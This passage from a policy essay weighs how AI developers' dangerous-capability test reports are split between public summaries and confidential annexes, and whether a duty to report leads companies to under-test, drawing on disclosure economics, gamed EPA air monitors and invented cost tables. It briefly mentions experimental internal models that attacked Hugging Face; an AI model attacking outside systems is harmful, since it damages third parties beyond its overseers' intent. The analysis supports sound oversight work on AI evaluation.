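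The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the two House bills on mandatory reporting, would create the incentive to over-report that worried Takáts. A developer could face heavy daily fines for failing to report a dangerous capability, while a needless report would cost it almost nothing, so a cautious lawyer would report every borderline score. With only a handful of developers, officials could call and ask which reports matter, which FinCEN can't do with about 335,000 filers. Officials could also require each developer to rank its findings by how much they worry its staff.

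### Who should see each part of an AI report

None of this evidence supports publishing everything or nothing. The sensible choice depends on the item.

| Part of the report | The public | Government and independent assessors | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | At release | As soon as the developer has it | Drinking-water studies |
| Method | At release | With the result | Outsiders' corrections of past reports |
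| Elicitation | Hours, tools and computing budget, at release | Exact prompts and software, with the result | METR's higher score for Sonnet 3.6 |
| Test questions | A redacted sample at release, and harmless questions once the test is retired | All of them, with the result | The case for keeping stress-test models secret |
| Successful attacks | Number and time taken, at release; details after a fix | Details at once | Mostly common sense |
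| Internal models | A summary at release or after six months | Every quarter, and at once if alarming | The attack on Hugging Face |

The headline result consists of the verdict on each capability threshold and the scores with and without safeguards. If an alarming result concerns a model already in use, the developer should have a short time to strengthen the safeguards before publishing the result. The law should fix that period in advance, because otherwise a company could always find a reason to delay.

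Publishing the method has the best ratio of benefit to risk. Outsiders used details such as how many virologists took a test and who marked the answers to reinterpret Google's results and to question Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1. These details don't help an attacker, so a developer that withholds them is more likely to be protecting itself than the public.

Only some details of elicitation should be published, because a prompt that draws out a dangerous ability in a test may do the same for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's compromise of publishing the hours spent on elicitation is a good minimum. The computing budget should be published too, because the outside reviewer needed that figure to question the RNA puzzle.

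Publishing test questions lets developers train on them, but this no longer matters once the test is retired. Some biology questions could still help an attacker, so they should never be published. Details of successful attacks should also go quickly to rival developers whose models may share the flaw.

There is least evidence about the effects of publishing results on internal models. Competitors and thieves could both use a published description of an unreleased model, to learn what is coming or what is worth stealing. But Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the experimental models that attacked it, and outsiders in that position have a fair claim to learn about such models eventually. The six-month delay is a guess, chosen because models go out of date quickly.

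### A public summary with an attested annex

Two linked documents might serve all these readers, though one can't. The developer would publish a summary and send the government a confidential annex containing everything the summary leaves out. An independent assessor would read both and sign an attestation, which would appear in the summary.

An attestation that reads "We have reviewed the annex and found it satisfactory" would be useless. A useful one for Heron 2, the imaginary model from earlier, might read as follows.

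> We read the withheld prompts and all ten transcripts of the virology test. We then ran the test with our own prompts and got a score of 44%, compared with the developer's 41%. The developer withheld four questions, and we agree that all four would help an attacker. We saw no results from models in internal use.

When the numbers and the method are published and the dangerous details go only to officials, outsiders can still challenge the results. Readers can also learn how far someone outside the company has checked the confidential details.

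Having an assessor check a confidential annex can fail if the developer chooses and pays the assessor, as plants did in Gujarat with bad results. The assessor can also make an honest mistake that outsiders can't point out because they can't see the annex. Having two assessors read a random sample of annexes would help, but it would cost more and show confidential material to more people.

Developers could also move so much into the confidential annex that little is left in the public summary. They face no penalty for withholding a detail, just as banks face none for filing a needless report, so lawyers will tend to withhold whatever looks awkward. The rules could make withholding slightly harder by requiring developers to give a reason and an expiry date for each item, and to publish the item on that date unless the assessor agrees to an extension.

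An office that held the successful attacks on every leading model would be an attractive target for hackers. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders got into some of FinCEN's systems in November 2026, though investigators had so far found no evidence that they had reached the database of bank reports. The most dangerous material should probably stay on the developer's premises, where officials can read it, even though this makes it harder for them to compare different companies' annexes.

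### What would settle it

A government institute could measure how much outsiders contribute by publishing a randomly chosen half of the confidential annexes that are a year old, after removing anything still dangerous. Before publication, officials would write down every problem they had found in all of the annexes. The more additional problems outsiders found in the published half, the more the government would be losing by keeping annexes secret.

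The danger of publication can also be measured before any harm is done. Two equally skilled red teams would attack the same model, one with a draft of the public report and one without it. The developer would have little reason to black out more of the draft if it saved the first team no time. If it saved them days, someone could work out which paragraph had helped.

It would be harder to find out whether AI companies improve because people read their reports or because they had to write them, since there are too few developers to repeat the water study. But before a model is tested, a regulator could randomly choose which of its less sensitive results the developer must publish and which it must report only in confidence. If safeguards then improved just as much in the confidential areas over the next few models, the improvement would be due to writing the reports, and legislators could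 keep more of the report secret without losing that benefit.

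## Does a duty to report lead companies to test less?

If the law requires a developer to report bad test results, the developer has a reason not to find any. It could run fewer tests, run them too late to affect the release, or put little work into drawing out what the model can do. Such under-testing would weaken every kind of reporting rule, including those that rely on audits or confidential annexes, because auditors and officials can't review tests that were never run.

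Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with models of companies that sell products of uncertain quality. They started from a result suggesting that governments might not have to require disclosure.

### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, because anyone can count the apples later, but can stay silent. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". Likewise, a buyer who hears "at least six" should assume there are exactly six, since a seller with more would have said so. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so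 states the true number.

With many sellers, the one with the best product discloses its quality first. The second-best seller then has the same reason to disclose, because it is now the best of those still silent, and so on until only the worst seller is silent. Economists call this "unraveling". Paul Milgrom reached the same result in the same year, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010). If unraveling worked for AI, officials could assume that a missing biology result was a terrible one, and no law would have to require companies to report it.

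The prediction that sellers will voluntarily disclose their quality often fails in practice. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it, including that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't disclose their hygiene reports until the law required it.

For AI, the assumption least likely to hold is that everyone knows the seller has the information. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, credit Dye in 1985 and Jung and Kwon in 1988 with showing that without this assumption, sellers with bad news stay silent and pass for sellers with no news. For example, a PhD student whose paper was rejected by a journal can avoid mentioning the rejection to employers, who can't tell whether the journal has replied yet.

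Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, that tests are always accurate, and that developers publish the results that show no dangerous capability and hide the rest.

| Share of models that developers test | Models with no published result | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 100% |
| 90% | 280 | 71% |
| Half | 600 | 33% |
| None | 1,000 | 20% |

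If developers test every model and disclose only good results, the regulator can conclude that any model without a disclosed result is dangerous. If they test only half of their models, a missing result raises the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to just 33%, because the regulator can't tell whether the developer withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had published about testing their models. Five mentioned no tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. Three of those five (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) also mentioned none for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or deceptive behaviour. Readers couldn't tell whether these companies had run no tests or had withheld results they disliked. But more companies do sometimes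 start to disclose voluntarily. Ho and Berg had found no information about xAI's biological testing that summer, but xAI had since published scores on several biology tests.

### What a duty to disclose does to testing

A legal duty to report makes companies reveal results they would otherwise hide, but it also makes testing less attractive. For example, Dranove and Jin write that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found. They attribute the idea to Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994).

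*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains why a duty to disclose can lead companies to test less. In its model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product does. Without a duty to disclose, a company advertises a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one. Testing is worth less to the company if it has to reveal both.

The duty also helps developers that never test. Without it, buyers suspect any silent developer of hiding a bad result. If every developer obeys the law, a silent developer doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. In the example above, the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous then falls back to 20%, no matter how many other developers test.

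A duty to report makes every test result public, whereas voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more but release only the good results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, and they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which. Their argument for voluntary disclosure seems weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the extra results companies disclose are all good and a regulator mainly needs the bad ones. The argument still has some force, since a developer that privately finds a dangerous capability may strengthen its safeguards, which it wouldn't do if it had never tested.

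Companies will probably test too little even when the law makes them disclose. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that a company gains half of what society gains from learning about a risk, because it can't charge its customers for the whole benefit. Their calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The shortfall is probably larger for AI, since most of the people an attack would harm aren't customers.

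Less testing isn't always a loss, though. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who can keep quiet have too strong an incentive to investigate. Some of them pay for a test only in the hope of a good result they can disclose. In that model, a duty to disclose benefits society when it applies to sellers.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this favourable conclusion depends on the seller and the buyer knowing equally little beforehand. In their example, an owner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could check, but an owner who has to show buyers the report may prefer to skip the survey and sell the house as an ordinary one. The duty therefore discourages surveys by the owners who most need them.

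AI developers are probably in the same position as that owner. Their staff have watched the model through training and have often used it before the formal tests begin. A developer that already suspects its model has dangerous biology skills has the most reason to limit its biology tests.

In a model by DeMarzo and colleagues, sellers who design their own pass/fail tests make them too easy to pass. These sellers disclose voluntarily, so weak tests can arise without a reporting duty. They also prefer tests that are accurate and likely to give a clear result, so the model predicts low pass marks rather than sloppy work.

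### The developer's arithmetic

Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and that a bad result would cost its developer $100 million in delay, extra safeguards and lost sales. A thorough test costs $2 million and detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present. A thin test costs $1 million and detects it 30% of the time. Neither raises false alarms. (All these numbers are invented.)

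| | Thorough test | Thin test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running it | $2 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Chance of a bad result | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| Expected cost of a bad result | $18 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Total expected cost | $20 million | $7 million | $0 |

The thin test costs the developer $13 million less overall. Only $1 million of that comes from the lower price of the test, and the other $12 million comes from finding less. Not testing is cheaper still if staying silent costs the developer nothing.

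Thorough testing is the better financial choice for the company only if the expected penalty for thin testing exceeds $13 million. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if officials notice half of all thin tests, the fine has to be more than $26 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a thin test doesn't by itself violate the law.

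A fine only for thin tests would also backfire, because the developer could avoid it by not testing at all. To prevent that, the expected penalty for skipping the test would have to exceed $20 million.

The law could instead punish developers when someone later finds a dangerous capability that they missed. The thorough test leaves a 2% chance that the model has an undetected capability, and the thin test leaves 14%. To offset the $13 million advantage of thin testing, the expected penalty for each missed capability has to exceed about $108 million, because thorough testing lowers the chance of a miss by only 12 percentage points. If only one missed capability in four is discovered, the fine itself has to be over $430 million. A developer that skips the test misses the capability 20% of the time, so an expected penalty of just over $111 million would also make skipping more expensive than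 thorough testing.

Real developers have other reasons to test properly. Many of their staff worry about these dangers, and a company that caused a disaster might not survive it. Customers or officials might also reward a clean result. If they rewarded only clean results from thorough tests, a reward of about $16 million would make the thorough test better for the developer than the thin one, and about $24 million would make it better than not testing. But if they can't tell the two tests apart, a reward adds to the thin test's advantage over the thorough one, because the thin test comes out clean 94% of the time and the thorough one only 82%.

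### Monitors that miss the worst days

American air quality rules show how people behave when they know nobody will be measuring. In counties with too many fine particles in the air, new factories must use the cleanest available technology whatever the price, and a county that stays over the limit can lose approval for highway projects. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites take readings on only one day in six, and it publishes the year's dates in advance. By the agency's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 with daily readings.

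*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution around sites that monitored the air only one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap grew to over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and it almost disappeared when the same county had recently had clean air.

Sites with daily readings showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared when a site on the six-day schedule closed. Weather can't easily explain the gap, since it doesn't follow the EPA's calendar. Local governments may have helped to reduce pollution on days when the monitors were running. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that they were 10% more likely on those days to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

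The average gap of 1.6% is small, but the readings were least representative in the counties closest to breaking the rules. Similarly, banks understated their risks most when they were short of capital.

A local agency can also stop measuring pollution. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge for political revenge, causing days of traffic jams in New Jersey. A nearby pollution monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

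*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined that monitor's record on other days. The monitor normally collected about 88% of its readings, but on days when Jersey City issued a pollution alert, the rate fell by 28 percentage points, or about a third. The city bases its alerts on its own forecasts, so people there knew when bad air was coming.

The same test on 1,359 monitors across the country found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of similar behaviour. A monitor in a county that was already violating the standards was 64% more likely to look suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state. Testing so many monitors will produce some false alarms. Mu and colleagues used several methods to limit them, but still call the monitors they picked out only "interesting". EPA officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance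 before periods of high pollution. The researchers replied that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record.

The rules make this easy, because a monitor may usually miss up to 25% of its required readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was the same as on the other days. Mu and colleagues used readings from neighbouring monitors to estimate that, at the suspicious sites, fine particles exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23% of the missing days.

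The studies show that when a law requires testing but leaves predictable gaps, some of the people responsible will arrange for bad days to go untested. Most of the monitors that Mu and colleagues tested didn't look suspicious, though. Neither study shows that a duty to report reduces testing overall, and many of these monitors would probably not exist without the Clean Air Act.

### Chemicals that nobody has to test

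American chemical law comes closer to a pure duty to report. The Toxic Substances Control Act, quoted in the EPA's *Basic Information*, requires a company to inform the agency immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk. The EPA normally expects the report within 30 days. For certain very serious health effects, it treats a chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence that people are exposed to it, so an alarming laboratory result alone can trigger the duty.

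A company that has never tested its chemical has nothing to report, and the law does not generally require companies to test existing chemicals. An older version of EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks* explains that the agency could demand tests by issuing a rule, but only after finding that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. A company could therefore leave its chemical untested until EPA had justified a demand for tests.

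Congress strengthened the law in 2016. The EPA has since ordered companies to provide more data on nine of the next 20 chemicals whose risks it is evaluating, which suggests that the companies' existing data on many of them weren't good enough.

We can tell from the law's wording that companies had a reason not to test, but not how many skipped tests for that reason. Some would have skipped them anyway to save money.

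Legislators writing AI laws could easily repeat the mistake, and the AI Incident Reporting Act now before the House has the same gap. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to carry out the assessments they promise in their own frameworks, but a developer that wants to test less can promise fewer assessments.

### What AI developers have done

The clearest case of weak elicitation is still Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 where METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Anthropic had also once planned to give its models ten attempts at tasks of this kind, but its 2025 reports gave results for a single attempt.

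A reporting duty can't explain that gap, because Anthropic published the score voluntarily. The company may have had less time than METR, less practice with the tasks, or less desire to see a high score. The case is a reason to worry about under-testing, but it isn't evidence of the motive.

The evidence from 2026, the first year of SB 53, is ambiguous. The public documents don't show whether OpenAI skipped some of the assessments behind its missing risk tiers or only failed to report them. The time developers allow for testing is just as hard to judge, because SB 53 lets them publish their results on the day of release. A developer that got its results the night before can comply as well as one that had them for a month.

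However, developers covered by the law have continued to find and publish alarming results. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking skills in detail, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cyberattacks. If the duty had severely discouraged testing, there would probably be fewer reports like these.

The two frank reports about hacking may not be typical. A model that can break into computers can also defend them, so an alarming hacking result can help to sell the model. Hardly any customer will pay more for a model because it can help to make a virus. If a duty to report discourages testing, the effect should therefore be stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, and the two reports are weak evidence that biology tests are equally thorough.

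### Making thorough testing pay

The rows below use the invented numbers from earlier to compare remedies. Each row shows a developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, under a different rule. A developer that cared only about money would choose the option with the lowest cost in each row. The retests detect the capability 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the developer's.

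| Rule | Thorough test | Thin test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report results and nothing else | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Expected penalty of 25 for a thin test or none | 20 | 32 | 25 |
| A bad result costs 50 instead of 100 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| A bad result costs 50, and the expected penalty is 12 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| The government retests every model | 21.8 | 19.6 | 18 |
| The same, plus 40 for each missed capability it finds | 22.5 | 24.6 | 25.2 |

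The second row is a minimum testing rule backed by a serious penalty. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what companies find out, a duty to disclose would not discourage testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous.

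A list of required AI tests would have the same gaps. The law could instead set how much effort developers must put into testing. It could require them to test a version without safeguards, with good tools and several attempts, and to keep adding computing power until the score stops rising or they reach a set budget. This would also partly address DeMarzo and colleagues' concern, since they find that a regulator can make voluntary tests more informative by raising the pass mark.

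Requiring developers to report how much effort they put into testing takes fewer resources. It lets officials tell thorough tests from superficial ones and reward the developers that test thoroughly. If those developers get the same treatment as everyone else, they have no reason to spend more hours on testing. Hours are also easy to exaggerate, so the report should include the computing budget and the number of attempts, which an auditor can check against the logs.

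Under pre-registration, a developer gives officials a list of its planned tests, with their settings and dates, before it runs any of them, and must then account for every test on the list. Without the list, officials can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding results or has none. If a developer says nothing about a registered test, officials know that it either ran the test and withheld the result or skipped a test it had promised to run, so they can again treat silence as a bad sign.

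Officials need a rule for tests that a developer registers and then drops. The EPA's practice of ignoring days with missing air-monitor readings is the wrong model. Mu and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with estimates from nearby monitors. Their estimates explained 81% of the variation in fine-particle readings on days when they could check, but they could fill only 39% of the gaps because the other monitors were too far away to fill the rest. In a later version, published in 2026, they also consider satellites.

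If a developer has not run a test, an AI regulator could assume that the developer's model would have done as well as the most capable rival model whose result the regulator has. A developer that thought this unfair could run the test. Pre-registration works best together with a required minimum of testing effort, because a developer can otherwise register a test that takes little effort and run it as planned.

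Government retesting gives developers less reason to avoid finding dangerous capabilities, because a retest will probably find them anyway. If the government retests every model, the thin test's advantage shrinks from $13 million to about $2 million, and a modest extra penalty for missed capabilities reverses it. If the government could retest only one model in four, a missed capability would have to cost the developer about $500 million when a retest found it to remove that advantage. With so few assessors, a regulator would probably have to concentrate on models close to a danger threshold. It should also retest without notice, since Zou's results show that people take advantage of a published schedule.

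Limits on lawsuits, such as the safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues propose, could remove part of the $100 million cost by protecting developers who candidly report bad news. The third row shows that this protection alone doesn't make thorough testing the best choice, because the thin test is still cheaper to run and still finds less. But it roughly halves the penalty needed to make the developer choose thorough testing, which matters where legislators won't agree to large fines.

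A developer that finds its model is dangerous should still have to bear the expense of delaying it or strengthening its safeguards, because a law that spared it this expense would defeat the purpose of testing. Bar-Gill and Porat consider another way to reduce the burden of disclosure, in which a seller has to disclose bad news only after the sale. This encourages more investigation than a duty to disclose beforehand. For AI, it would mean learning about a danger after the release, which is too late for a model that anyone can download. It might suit minor risks that a developer can still correct after release.

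Legislators shouldn't assume that higher fines for hiding results will lead to more disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more. The effect may not carry over to AI developers, who would pay fines to the state and not to their customers.

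Requiring a minimum level of testing effort, combined with pre-registration, looks like the best place to start, because neither needs many new experts and each makes up for the other's main weakness.

### Measuring the missing tests

Regulators could use records that developers already keep to check whether a reporting law reduces testing. For each model released before and after the law took effect, a developer would list the tests it planned, completed and abandoned, the number of attempts and computing power it used for each, and the days between the last result and the release. A fall in these numbers would be weak evidence by itself, because developers also drop tests for good reasons, such as when every new model passes them.

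Comparing tests for dangerous capabilities with coding tests would help show whether a reporting law leads companies to test less. High coding scores help sell models, so developers have a strong reason to bring out a model's full ability on those tests. If a developer gave its model ten attempts and the best tools on a coding benchmark but one attempt and basic tools on a comparable hacking test, it would need to explain the difference. If the difference grew after the law took effect, and grew most for biology tests, the law would be the most likely cause.

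An experiment could give a firmer answer. A regulator would take a set of less sensitive tests and, before the developer ran them, randomly choose half of them whose results the developer would have to report. An independent assessor would then rerun all the tests, with the same generous budget for each, and tell officials only how far its scores exceeded the developer's in each half. A larger gap in the half that had to be reported would mean that the duty was causing weaker testing. If the gap were the same in both halves, the cause of any weak testing would lie elsewhere, perhaps in a lack of time or skill.

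With so few developers, the experiment could miss a small effect for years, but a difference as large as the one between 0.21 and 0.51 would probably show up after a few dozen tests.
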